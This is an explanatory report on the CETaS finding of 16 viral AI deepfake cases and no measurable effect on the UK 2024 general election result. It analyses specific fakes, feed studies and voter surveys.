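# The Alan Turing Institute's finding of few viral AI deepfakes and no measurable effect in the 2024 UK general election

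## Why deepfakes were feared before the July 2024 election

In September 2024 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reported 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign for the UK general election of 4 July 2024, but found no evidence that they had changed the result. The same study covered that summer's French and European Parliament elections, and CETaS reached the same conclusion about all three, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's news item *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

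CETaS is a policy research centre within the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It opened in June 2022 to inform British security policy through research on new technology. On the day it launched, it released an analysis of how disinformation was being used in the war in Ukraine, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022).

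In 2024 CETaS published three reports on AI and elections, all under the main title *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. *The Threat to the UK General Election* (the "May briefing") came out on 29 May, five weeks before the vote, and set out what might go wrong and what regulators could still do about it. *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections*, the September briefing, contains the count of 16 cases. The November report, *Safeguarding Future Elections*, concentrated on recommendations and added the US presidential election, where CETaS again found no measurable effect on the result. Sam Stockwell, a research associate at the centre, was the lead author on all three.

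### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video from a written request. During the UK campaign, a Russian-linked operation known as CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken British support for military aid to Ukraine. CETaS described the operation in *AI disinformation* (2024), an article it wrote for The Strategist shortly after the vote.

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A fake recording of the Mayor of London, discussed below, is a typical example. Many people use the word more loosely for anything AI has generated, so two people who say they have seen a deepfake may mean different things.

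Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's motives. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, points out that the same file can change category as people share it. A forger who posts a fake recording to damage a candidate is spreading disinformation, while a voter who believes the recording and forwards it to friends is spreading misinformation.

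Astroturfing means using many fake or coordinated accounts to make a view or candidate look more popular than it is, for instance by posting thousands of admiring comments about one party under other people's posts. It predates generative AI and can be done without it.

### A year of elections and cheap fakes

About four billion people in more than 60 countries were eligible to vote in 2024, and tools for making convincing fakes had just become available to nearly all of them. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2024) warned in its annual report that generative AI had made misinformation cheap, easy and quick to spread, and so plausible that nobody could quickly tell whether it was real.

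Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an atomic bomb. The Munich Security Conference cited her remark along with a World Economic Forum ranking and a UNESCO poll. The ranking placed AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and the poll found that majorities in all 16 countries surveyed worried about it. *Don't Panic Yet*, in a review of such predictions, cites a 2023 forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

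People who feared deepfakes had Slovakia's 2023 election in mind. Two days before polls opened on 30 September, someone posted audio in which an opposition party leader and a journalist appeared to plot to rig the vote. Slovak law bars the media and politicians from making campaign announcements in those last two days, which made a public rebuttal difficult. Meta's rules on manipulated media then covered only video. People therefore worried about timing as much as realism, because a fake could appear too late for anyone to answer it.

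### The Starmer and Khan recordings

Britain had its own case eight days after the Slovak vote. On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party conference opened in Liverpool, a pseudonymous X account with around 3,600 followers posted a recording in which the party leader, Keir Starmer, seemed to swear at his staff. The clip had more than 1.5 million views within three days, according to Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing at his* (2023).

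This clip may well be an AI deepfake, as people usually describe it, but the evidence is mixed. Full Fact found nothing to suggest that the recording was genuine, and could not establish whether AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator had produced it. An audio professional it consulted found no AI "glitches", and some of his tests pointed towards a real recording, but he also managed to clone Starmer's voice very realistically. The detection company Reality Defender, working from a copy of a copy, put the probability of manipulation at 75%. The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* reports that a British government analysis confirmed the clip to be fake, though the government's reasoning is not public. The account's owner had earlier posted that he was "unequivocally PRO smear tactics" and counted himself among those who lied about Starmer.

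Politicians from both sides responded quickly. Two Conservative MPs, including the security minister Tom Tugendhat, told people to ignore the clip or not to share it, while their party was trailing Labour by about 17 points. X did not remove the clip. The episode showed how hard it is to disprove a short recording with no background noise or names to check, but it was weaker evidence that such a recording can hurt a candidate.

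The second case began on 9 November 2023, when a TikTok account posted what sounded like a secret recording of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London. The voice disparaged Remembrance weekend, demanded that a pro-Palestinian march that weekend take precedence, and boasted of controlling the Metropolitan Police. The clip spread quickly, including among far-right groups, and set off a surge of hateful comments against Khan. On 11 November, counter-protesters, some with far-right connections, clashed with police in central London.

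"We almost had serious disorder," Khan said in the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious*. He thought the fake had made tensions worse, and that similar audio could do harm in a close election or referendum. He may be right, but the clip appeared during an existing row over the march. The prime minister had already called the march disrespectful and the home secretary had wanted it cancelled, so nobody can say how much the fake added to the trouble.

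The BBC reporter traced the recording to the person behind the TikTok account, who denied making it and said he posted "news that could be real with a sense of humour". Cases like this make the distinction between misinformation and disinformation hard to apply, because it depends on intent, which people can deny. The owner of a larger account that had helped spread the clip apologised. The police concluded that the audio was not a criminal offence, according to the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*. Britain had no criminal law aimed specifically at this sort of fake.

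By the spring of 2024 the two clips had become the standard British examples of deepfakes. The Institute for Government used them to introduce *General election*, its panel on the threat from AI and disinformation, along with a robocall that had imitated Joe Biden's voice before an American primary.

The public was also uneasy. In YouGov's *How much impact, if any, do you think attempts to use AI‑generated* (2024), a poll of 4,726 adults in Great Britain on 31 May 2024, 49% expected deepfake videos of politicians to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the general election, though only 14% expected a great deal. The question didn't define "impact", so respondents could have meant anything from a changed result to a brief setback for one candidate. It also asked only about video, although the fakes that had made the news in Britain were sound recordings. The poll measured what people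 expected, while surveys during the campaign asked voters what they had actually seen.

### The May briefing

CETaS published its first report two days before that poll, and its tone was much calmer than the mood at the time. The report's best-known finding is that there were examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections "taking place since January 2023 or forthcoming in 2024", according to Horton (2024), in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, and UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election*. The news site TechInformed shortened this to 19 of 112 elections "since January 2023", which makes it look as if CETaS had found interference in about 17% of completed elections.

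Some of the 112 elections had yet to take place, and those still months away had had less time to attract fakes, so the share among completed elections was probably higher than 19 in 112. The 19 also seem to include elections not yet held. In its Strategist article, CETaS wrote of similar findings in "18 other elections", and adding the UK makes 19. If that is how CETaS reached the total, the UK was counted before anyone had voted, presumably because of clips like Starmer's. An election was counted if it had examples of interference, so the figure doesn't measure how much interference there was or how many people saw it.

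CETaS compared election results with what the polls had led people to expect, and found little evidence that AI had caused the defeat of a candidate who should otherwise have won. Stockwell explained the reasoning before the vote to Green (2024), in *Technology*, an article for the International Bar Association. He said that polling in Argentina, Poland and Slovakia showed no major drop in support for the candidates concerned when the viral deepfakes appeared.

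This comparison is a coarse test, because polls are routinely wrong by a few points and a small shift would go undetected. Slovakia is an especially difficult example because the best-known fake there came out two days before voting, leaving pollsters almost no time to measure a change. The comparison can probably rule out a collapse in a candidate's support, but little that is subtler. Stockwell did not claim more for it, and he added that effects might still appear in future.

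CETaS doubted that deepfakes would directly affect results well before it had any British cases to count. Alexander Babuta, the centre's director, said in May 2024 that there was "no clear evidence of a result being changed by AI" anywhere in the world, and that people should not overplay the idea that elections were no longer secure. Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, took nearly the same position, reporting "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected results across 2024. The September finding therefore contradicted a widespread fear, but nothing CETaS itself had predicted.

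In May, CETaS was worried about slower damage. Voters were becoming unsure whether material was real, which undermined trust in online sources in general. Deepfakes were stirring up hatred against the politicians they imitated, which risked their safety, and some politicians were exploiting AI disinformation for their own gain. CETaS also thought that the press was inflating public anxiety by heavily covering the few examples that existed.

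It sorted the threats by target:

- Campaign threats aim to change how voters behave or what they think of a candidate or an issue. A faked endorsement would be one.
- Information threats degrade what voters have to go on, and can leave them confused about whether the outcome is sound. AI-written fake news articles belong here.
- Infrastructure threats go after the systems and people that run an election, for example with AI-generated phishing emails to election officials, or by stealing documents and leaking them.

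CETaS paired these categories with a timeline. Before polling day it expected smears, deceptive adverts and false claims that a candidate had withdrawn. Around the vote it expected deepfake attacks and confusion about how, where and when to vote. Afterwards the likely fakes were premature declarations of victory and invented evidence of fraud. The timeline had a practical purpose, since officials have a different amount of time to respond at each stage.

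CETaS addressed most of its recommendations to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections. It asked them to issue guidelines on the fair use of AI in campaigning, seek voluntary agreements from the parties, and require clear labels on AI-generated election material. It also asked them to work with the press regulator IPSO on guidance for reporting suspected AI content, particularly on polling day, when broadcasting restrictions apply. It wanted the Electoral Commission to add advice on AI fakes to its voter information. CETaS proposed that the government's election security bodies hold rehearsals with local officials, the media and social media companies, using a simulated deepfake of a candidate or a simulated attempt to suppress votes. It also proposed that they keep a live archive of AI material from recent elections.

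Neither regulator took up the central request. The Electoral Commission told Green that regulating the content of campaign material would need a new legal framework, and that it would monitor the effect of AI at the election. Ofcom promised to consider the recommendations carefully but said that the conduct of political parties was outside its remit. A bill to create an AI authority had failed to pass in the rush of business before Parliament was dissolved on 30 May. Stockwell accepted that emergency legislation was not an option and pointed to Ireland, where the electoral commission had published a voluntary framework for online platforms before local elections. Britain had nothing comparable for its parties when the campaign began, so new rules cannot explain the small number of viral cases that followed.

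### The vote

Labour won 411 seats on 4 July, the Conservatives 121, the Liberal Democrats 72, the Scottish National Party 9 and Reform UK 5, according to UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. Some outlets give Labour 412 because they count the Speaker's seat. Labour's 9,708,716 votes were 33.7% of the 28,809,340 valid votes cast across the UK. The Conservatives took 23.7%, Reform UK 14.3% and the Liberal Democrats 12.2%. Parliament's table lists Labour at 35.4% because it calculates shares among registered parties in Great Britain only.

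Labour finished about 2.9 million votes and 290 seats ahead of the Conservatives, so deepfakes would have had to change a huge number of votes to change who governed. Far fewer would be enough to tip a close constituency, and such a shift could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

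## The 16 viral cases and the case for no effect on the result

For the September briefing, Stockwell gathered public reports and news articles about AI misuse around the three elections and counted the confirmed cases that had gone viral. He found 16 in the UK and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. He later told a parliamentary committee that CETaS had monitored "open-source literature", meaning material that anyone can read. A fake was therefore unlikely to be counted unless a journalist, fact-checker or researcher had already noticed it.

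Sources differ on the study's dates. The IET gave June and July 2024, while MIT Technology Review gave May to August. Most likely, the shorter period covers the elections themselves, which ran from 6 June to 7 July, and the longer one covers the months in which Stockwell collected reports about them. Either way, the UK count should include late May, because Rishi Sunak called the election on 22 May and Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026) inquiry that the 16 examples came from "across the whole campaign period".

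Neither press reports of the briefing nor Stockwell's evidence to MPs gives a threshold in views or shares for what CETaS called "viral", and the best-known fakes of the campaign ranged from tens of thousands of views to more than a million. These accounts also give the total without listing the cases. CETaS, journalists or academics documented the incidents described here, but each incident may or may not be among the 16.

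### Smears, jokes and scams

CETaS wrote in The Strategist that most of the misleading AI content that went viral came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. The best-documented group was a network of left-leaning X users whom the BBC's Marianna Spring tracked down during the campaign. In early June one of its accounts, Men for Wes, posted a clip from a BBC politics programme, doctored so that Wes Streeting, then Labour's shadow health secretary, seemed to mutter "silly woman" about his colleague Diane Abbott.

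The network also used replies to make the clip more believable. The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* reports that an account called "Murray" claimed to be a floor manager on the programme and vouched for the footage. Another user said that the BBC had pulled the episode from its streaming service, which might have discouraged people from checking. "Murray" claimed to be a sound engineer when the network shared a fake of another Labour candidate, Luke Akehurst, insulting the voters of his prospective seat. Some members appeared to coordinate on a chat server where they were called a "Shitposting Army". Shitposting means posting ironic, low-effort material to provoke people and derail discussion. The person behind Men for Wes told Spring that the aim was to "muddy the water", and described this as a corrective to politicians who misrepresent themselves.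 X suspended the account after her investigation.

The network's biggest success came on 3 July, the day before the vote, when an X account created in June posted audio in which someone asks Streeting whether he cares about innocent Palestinians being killed. A voice like his swears and says that he doesn't. The post had over 823,000 views that day, according to Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* (2024), and Spring later put the total above a million. A PA news agency fact check, published by the Jersey Evening Post as *Social media user ‘sworn at by Streeting’ has history of fake videos* (2024), found that the account had a history of posting manipulated clips of senior Labour politicians. PA could not prove beyond doubt that this clip was manipulated.

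Streeting called the clip so poor that "shallow fake" was a better name for it than deepfake, and he may have been right about how it was made. Full Fact could not tell whether it was made with AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator. Southern (2024), in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, judged that both Streeting clips were human impressions. The Akehurst video used AI to move his mouth, but she thought the voice was another impression and that hardly anyone was meant to believe the video. She criticised the BBC for putting jokes, remixes and serious deepfakes in one category.

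CETaS seems to have used the broad category too, since Stockwell cites the BBC's report on the network as evidence that people made deepfakes of politicians. If the 16 cases include clips like these, fewer than 16 depended on AI. But Southern's distinction is less helpful for judging harm. Another politician contacted Streeting after initially believing the July audio, and several X users told Spring that they no longer knew what to trust.

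Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that CETaS warned about realistic satire that some voters took as fact. Plenty of satire carried no such risk. One popular series of videos showed Starmer, Sunak, Nigel Farage and Boris Johnson playing Minecraft together. Climate campaigners also made a clearly labelled parody of a BBC debate programme, with a deepfake of its presenter, to complain that the election debates ignored the environment. A faked image of Starmer in a Palestinian flag T-shirt was easier to mistake for a real one.

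Some deepfakes showed politicians but had little to do with the election. McLoughlin (2024), in *The threat to democracy that wasn't*, found fake videos of Sunak and Starmer in Facebook's ad library, but these were crude financial scams, presumably meant to make money rather than influence voters.

Some people made sexual deepfakes of women politicians, which Channel 4 News exposed three days before the vote. Many of the women said they felt distressed or "sick". Stockwell treats this material separately from misinformation and worries that it could discourage women from standing in future. Such harm would be serious even if it changed no votes, and a study of election results would not detect it.

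### The pro-Russian pages and CopyCop

Stockwell's written evidence also describes Facebook pages that used xenophobic AI-generated images to promote pro-Kremlin positions. He attributes the pages to "state-sponsored networks linked to the Russian government", though the public evidence for that is suggestive but incomplete. He cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation investigation that exposed part of a network British reporters were also investigating. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024) reports that the network consisted of six pages run from Nigeria. Four pushed far-right content, two pushed far-left content, and all six were hostile to Ukraine.

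Researchers who examined the pages recognised methods that Russian operations often use, such as promoting opposite narratives at the same time, though one of them said other groups use these methods too. The reporters also linked a page to a Nigerian man who had worked for a technology company in Belgrade, and Russia has used Serbian entities before. None of this proves who paid for the network. CETaS was more careful in August 2024, writing only of "possible links to Russia".

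The pages had more than 200,000 followers between them, but Facebook said most were outside the UK, mainly in Vietnam, and that this was consistent with artificially inflated popularity. A researcher looked at the 600 accounts that engaged most often and found that the majority listed British locations. Both findings could be true if the operators bought followers to make the pages look popular and then attracted some real British users. Facebook took the pages down in the last days of the campaign.

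CopyCop, the operation that used chatbots to rewrite news stories about Ukraine, had strong connections to Doppelganger, a disinformation network affiliated with Russia. Its operators left their instructions to the chatbots in many of the published articles, and Stockwell recalled one that said something like "Russia is good, Ukraine is bad". Few people engaged with the articles at first. Russian media influencers then shared some of them with tens of thousands of users, often hiding their origin so that they would seem to come from a credible outlet. It isn't clear how many of those users could vote in Britain.

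### The candidate accused of being AI

Thousands of people wrongly suspected that Mark Matlock, who stood for Reform UK in the London seat of Clapham and Brixton Hill, did not exist. Full Fact found that one post saying his leaflet photograph looked AI-generated was shared almost 6,000 times, and that a TikTok video questioning his existence had over 200,000 views. Matlock said that someone had altered the picture to change his tie and suit. He missed the election count because he had pneumonia, and doubters took his absence as further evidence that he wasn't real.

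The rumour spread widely after polling day, so it is unlikely to have lost him many votes, but it did lead to online abuse against him. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk about AI for making it easier for conspiracy theories like this to spread. Although the rumour was false, the picture really had been altered, and Reform admitted that a few of its candidates were "paper candidates" who did not campaign.

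### Why CETaS saw no effect on the result

CETaS argued that the fakes made no meaningful difference because there was little AI content compared with other misleading material, most people who engaged with the AI content already agreed with it, and older tactics had more effect.

The low volume of AI fakes is the best-supported part of this argument. Spring followed the campaign through the accounts of 24 fictional voters. In the BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected*, she reported seeing many posts from activists and supporters but no "tsunami of AI fakes". McLoughlin also found few convincing fake images or videos.

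But neither of them could see much of what people sent each other privately. Spring's fictional voters had no friends or group chats, and McLoughlin warned that disinformation may have spread in private groups that researchers struggle to enter. CETaS had the same limitation, because a fake that stayed inside a neighbourhood WhatsApp group would rarely become a news story. A count of cases also gives a clip with 50,000 views the same weight as one with a million.

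Stockwell told MPs in 2026 that a single deepfake is probably not enough to change a vote, because people see so much other material over a campaign that lasts weeks. This is plausible for a clip that appears in early June, but less so for one that appears the day before the vote, when people have little time to see other material.

The claim that the audience already agreed with the fakes' message is weaker. Stockwell looked at people who reshared and amplified the fakes, and found that their affiliations or earlier posts matched the message. In his written evidence, he extends this finding to "those consuming deepfakes", a much larger group. When Full Fact checked the Streeting audio, it had 823,000 views but only thousands of likes and shares. Researchers can look up the politics of people who share a post publicly, but not of those who only watch it.

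Spring's project offers some indirect support for CETaS. She checked the feeds of three fictional voters in Halifax, a Labour seat the Conservatives were targeting. X recommended the fakes of Akehurst and Streeting to "Kieran", who followed a lot of content about civilians killed in Gaza, but not to "Maryam", who was undecided and not very interested in politics. So the recommendation system may have sent the clips mainly to people who were likely to agree with them. Three fictional voters in one town are a very small sample, though, and Spring also found an exception. A 64-year-old man who planned to switch from the Conservatives to Labour for the first time told her he had initially believed the "silly woman" clip could be real.

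Agreeing with a message also doesn't determine how someone will vote. A left-wing voter might already think Labour is callous about Gaza and still reluctantly intend to vote Labour. A fake that strengthens this view could push them towards an independent or the Greens, or persuade them to stay at home. CETaS is probably right that the fakes mostly reinforced existing opinions, but reinforcement can still affect votes when a party is losing support over one issue.

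CETaS found that most of the suspicious automated accounts relied on astroturfing, an older tactic, and that only a few circulated AI material. Southern cites the Conservatives' claim that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000 as an example of misleading content that didn't need AI. The party kept repeating the claim on television and in the press, even though fact-checkers repeatedly challenged it.

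This comparison shows that AI was a small part of the problem, but it is little help in estimating how many votes AI moved. Nobody has measured how many votes the bots moved either, and Spring noted little evidence that foreign fake accounts had ever changed anyone's mind. Old and new methods also worked together in the case of the Streeting clips. Real people helped spread them by writing misleading replies, so it makes little sense to credit their reach to AI alone or to leave AI out.

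Samuel Woolley, a disinformation researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told MIT Technology Review that it was too early for firm conclusions about AI's effect on elections, partly because there was too little data. Stockwell partly agreed, but thought the early evidence suggested that AI content was better at harassing politicians and causing confusion than at changing opinions on a large scale. He has also warned against confusing correlation with causation, and in its November report CETaS cautioned that going viral is not the same as having political impact, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

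Neither a million views nor a lack of evidence shows whether a clip changed votes. In a press release quoted at length in Penketh (2025), *BCS’ Response to the Speaker’s Conference*, the Turing Institute said there was "no evidence" of a meaningful impact. The IET restated this as a stronger claim, that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Supporting that claim would require a method that can detect an effect, and a collection of news reports can't do that.

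Labour finished so far ahead that the difference hardly matters for the national result. The size of that victory is better evidence than the count of 16 that deepfakes didn't change the national result, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the result in individual constituencies.

### Ilford North

Even a small effect could have changed the result in Streeting's own seat, Ilford North in east London. He won by 528 votes, with 15,647 to 15,119 for Leanne Mohamad, an independent and the granddaughter of Palestinian refugees, according to the Ilford Recorder's *Ilford North constituency general election result 2024* (2024). McLoughlin's chapter misprints the margin as "528 seats".

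Each voter who switched from Streeting to Mohamad would have narrowed the gap by two votes. If 264 had switched, the candidates would have tied on 15,383 votes each. If 265 had switched, about 1.7% of Streeting's voters, he would have lost his seat. If the clip had only persuaded his supporters to stay at home, 529 of them would have had to do so for him to lose.

The fake audio was about Gaza, the issue on which Streeting was most vulnerable to Mohamad. At least one person spreading it had the result in mind. This person, who claimed to live in Ilford, vouched for the recording, posted betting odds for the constituency, asked people to share them widely and pointed out that Streeting could lose his seat.

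Streeting kept his seat, so the smear did not change who represents Ilford North. Nobody knows whether it cost him any votes, because the million views could have come from X users anywhere in the world, and no one has published how many came from people who could vote there. Some constituents had already voted by post. Labour's share of the vote in the seat fell by 20.7 points from 2019, partly because of Gaza, and a recording posted the day before the election can explain very little of that fall. The clip may have won Streeting some sympathy, since he described it as the latest dirty tactic to "backfire".

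National polls, which CETaS used in its May briefing, would not show an effect in a single constituency. A better test would have been to survey Ilford North voters soon after the election, ask whether and when they had heard the recording, and compare those who had with similar voters who had not. McLoughlin thought the case deserved further study, but no such data are available.

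## What social media feeds and voter surveys recorded

No such survey exists for Ilford North, but several teams studied the national campaign without relying on journalists or fact-checkers to find fakes. Some monitored social media feeds, and others asked voters what they thought they had seen.

### Fakes in partisan feeds

In the most systematic feed study, *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, Anstead and Cammaerts (2025) of the London School of Economics (LSE) compared elections in the UK, the US, France and Belgium. For the UK, they set up two dummy accounts on each of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, one following prominent right-wing figures and organisations and the other following left-wing ones. Research assistants checked the feeds daily from 1 June to 12 July 2024 and saved any visual misinformation they found. Anstead and Cammaerts defined this broadly to include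 deepfakes, mock-ups, misleading graphs and real photographs with false labels.

The eight UK accounts yielded 161 items. AI had generated 41% of them, or about 66, and another 49% were images or videos doctored by simpler means. The UK was the only one of the four countries where ordinary editing was more common than AI.

Coders rated 14% of the items as credible, 10% as somewhat credible and 76% as not credible, meaning unlikely to fool even an inattentive user. About 52% of all items were satirical, compared with 46 of 70 (66%) on the left-wing accounts. UK items made with AI were less credible than the rest. If that means coders rated a smaller share of them as credible, the eight feeds contained at most about nine credible AI fakes in six weeks.

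That estimate may miss convincing fakes, because the assistants could only save what they recognised as misinformation. The sample therefore probably looks cruder than the feeds were. But the same method found convincing AI material in the US, where coders rated 69% of the AI items as credible, against 16% of the other items, so it can detect realistic fakes when they are common. The American result also suggests that the British material was crude more because of what people wanted to make than because of the limits of the technology.

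*AI-generated images* (Cashell, 2024), which reported early findings from a study with the BBC's research and development team, also found few political images realistic enough to mislead among those made with the image generator Midjourney. Cashell thought this might be partly because the company blocks such content. People mostly used Midjourney playfully, for memes, caricatures and pictures of politicians in films or video games. Rishi Sunak was the most popular British subject, often shown standing outside a flooded Downing Street after he announced the election in the rain.

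Neither study treats crude fakes as harmless. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), in *Seeing is believing?*, cite an AI image of Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab. Hardly anyone would mistake it for a photograph, but it expresses a hostile view of Muslims and of Starmer, and sharing it helps people who hold that view find one another. Cashell found similar images among far-right users of X, and a GB News presenter shared one of them. The argument that sharing such images helps extremist networks form is reasonable, but the LSE study collected images without following the people who shared them, so it can't show that any network grew as a result.

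### Why 66 items and 16 viral cases do not conflict

The LSE total is about four times the CETaS total, but the two studies counted different things. Anstead and Cammaerts counted whatever appeared in eight feeds, however small its audience. CETaS used public reports to find confirmed cases that had spread widely. A crude picture of Starmer in a Facebook group would count only towards the LSE total. A viral fake could be in both totals, or only in the CETaS total if it never reached the LSE study's dummy accounts.

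The 66 items, spread over 42 days and eight accounts, come to roughly one AI fake per account every five days. The accounts followed partisan figures, so political fakes probably appeared in their feeds more often than in an ordinary user's. The rate is rough because it depends on how long the assistants scrolled each day, but it is hard to reconcile with the predicted flood of fakes and to that extent supports CETaS.

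They fit less well with the CETaS argument that AI produced little of the misleading content. Stockwell gave false statements by politicians and social media influencers as examples of other formats, and the LSE study left out spoken and written claims of that kind. AI accounted for two in five of the fake or misleading visuals, a large share for tools that had been widely available for only a couple of years. Both findings can be true because visuals were only part of the misinformation in circulation.

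In *The challenges of studying visual misinformation during election campaigns*, the LSE researchers write that their dataset is neither exhaustive nor representative, and that a representative sample is almost impossible to define when every user gets a different feed. For ethical reasons, their dummy accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, so the platforms' algorithms had less data on them than on a real user. The researchers also could not tell what the platforms had removed or hidden. They began collecting ten days after Sunak called the election and focused on visuals, whereas several of the most worrying British fakes were sound recordings.

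### The BBC's fictional voters

The BBC project avoided one of these problems by imitating voters instead of partisans. Marianna Spring based her 24 characters on data and analysis from the National Centre for Social Research, placed them around the UK and ran their accounts on dozens of old phones.

In the characters' feeds, amateur videos about party policies sometimes did as well as the parties' own posts. Reform UK was especially prominent in the younger characters' feeds, and Spring kept finding the comment "Vote Reform UK" under political videos, posted by many different accounts. Users accused some accounts of being bots. She traced some of these to real people, and platforms removed others. The feeds also carried a false story, spread without AI, that Nigel Farage had staged an incident in which someone threw a milkshake at him.

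Spring's project was journalism, and she published examples and impressions without a tally, so her finding of no flood of AI fakes doesn't give a rate. It is still useful alongside the LSE study because her characters included less partisan people, and the dummy accounts might have missed fakes aimed at them.

Neither project covered private messages. Ofcom's *UK General Election news and opinion-formation survey 2024* (2024) gives a rough idea of how many people they reached. It found that 26% of adults had used social media for election news in the past week, compared with 49% for television. Only 10% of those social media users named WhatsApp, which is under 3% of all adults. Private groups probably reached more people than this, though the figures do not suggest a huge hidden audience. People may not think of a clip sent by a relative as news, and 16% of adults named word of mouth as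 a source.

### How many people said they had seen a deepfake

Ofcom polled 2,000 adults in each of four waves, on 19–20 June, 26–27 June, 3–4 July and 10–11 July, and combined the results because they barely changed. Overall, 27% said they had come across a deepfake in the past week, and 46% did not know whether they had. While 21% were confident that they could spot one, 57% were quite or very concerned about the effect of deepfakes during the campaign.

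A survey from the Alan Turing Institute produced a much smaller number. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, questioned 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The team worked in the Institute's public policy programme, so the survey was separate from the Institute's CETaS count.

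The researchers listed six political fakes that had circulated in Britain, including the Starmer and Khan recordings and a doctored picture of Sunak pouring a bad pint. They added five they had invented, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of people said they had encountered a real fake and 3.5% an invented one. The difference, 5.7% after rounding, is the paper's estimate of genuine recall.

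Margetts (2024), in *The AI election that wasn't*, rounded the 5.7% to "about 6%" of respondents who recalled political deepfakes. She directs public policy at the Institute and was one of the survey's authors. The 5.7% is an average for each of the six fakes on the list, though her wording makes it sound as if 94% of people had seen none. The share of the public who had seen at least one must lie between about 6%, if the same people saw all six, and 34%, if different people saw each one.

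Ofcom ran two more surveys that summer, which help to explain the gap between 6% and 27%. *Understanding misinformation* (2024) is based on a survey of 4,269 people aged 16 and over in the last week of the campaign, and *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) reported a June poll of 2,000 people in the same age range.

| Survey | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
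| Ofcom, election survey | Audio, images, video or text created with AI tools | Past week | 27% |
| Ofcom, misinformation survey | Fake or deceptive images or videos on any topic | Past four weeks | 20% |
| Ofcom, June poll | Video, pictures or audio made with AI to look real | Past six months | 43% |
| Sippy and colleagues | Any deepfake of a politician | Ever | 34% |
| Sippy and colleagues | A named political fake, on average, after correction for false recall | Ever | 5.7% |

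Ofcom's election survey defined a deepfake for respondents as any audio, image, video or text created using AI tools. It did not have to be deceptive or political, so a Minecraft parody or an advert written by a chatbot would count. The question in *Understanding misinformation* was narrower. The questionnaire for that survey, Ofcom's *Mis and Disinformation* (2024), asked about "fake or deceptive images/videos e.g. deep fakes" and covered written misinformation separately. The result was lower, 20% against 27%, even though the question covered four weeks instead of one. YouGov ran both surveys within weeks of each other, so the wording is a likelier explanation for the difference than any change in what people were seeing.

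Ofcom also defined "deepfake" differently elsewhere. Its July 2024 discussion paper, *Deepfake Defences*, limits the term to audio-visual content that misrepresents someone or something, which would exclude much of what the election survey allowed.

The Turing survey also shows, within a single group of people, that a general question and a specific one can produce very different numbers without either being wrong. When Sippy and colleagues asked respondents whether they had ever encountered a deepfake of a politician, 34% said yes. When they asked about particular fakes, the average was 9%, falling to under 6% after the correction.

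The surveys also differ in timing. The Turing team finished its survey on 5 June, a month before the vote, and the Starmer and Khan recordings on its list dated from 2023. Its 5.7% figure therefore reflects how well people remembered earlier fakes as the campaign began, and can't be used to check a count of what went viral later. Ofcom's survey waves did cover the campaign. The last one asked about the days when the Streeting audio was spreading, and the number of people who reported a deepfake did not rise markedly. This is weak evidence, though, because the question was broad enough to include chatbot text, so one clip would hardly affect the result.

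The bigger problem is that these surveys rely on self-reports. People who are fooled by a fake will not report it, and people who are suspicious of everything may report real pictures as fakes, as happened with Mark Matlock's picture. In the Turing survey, apparent recall fell by more than a third once the researchers corrected for people who said they remembered invented fakes. Ofcom had no such check on its 27% figure. Of those who thought they had come across a deepfake, 69% ignored it and only one in ten tried to verify it. Cooke (2026) reported a later poll by the think tank Demos in which a third of voters said they had seen political deepfakes before the 2026 local elections, but that poll also depends on what people believed they had seen.

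Answers in people's own words may be more informative. In *Understanding misinformation*, Ofcom asked people who had seen false or misleading material about UK politics to describe it. Deepfakes were not among the three most common answers, which were general election misrepresentations, unsupported claims about policies and accusations that parties were spreading misinformation. This agrees with CETaS that older kinds of misleading content were more prominent, at least in voters' minds.

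### Concern without much exposure

In the Turing survey, 90.4% of people were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes, far more than could recall any of the six examples. Margetts concluded that the most worrying evidence of an AI effect came from hype about AI more than from AI itself. She may be right that publicity caused much of the concern, but the survey had no question about where people's worries came from. Those worries also extended beyond elections, with more people concerned about child sexual abuse material (94.3%) than about effects on election results (87.4%).

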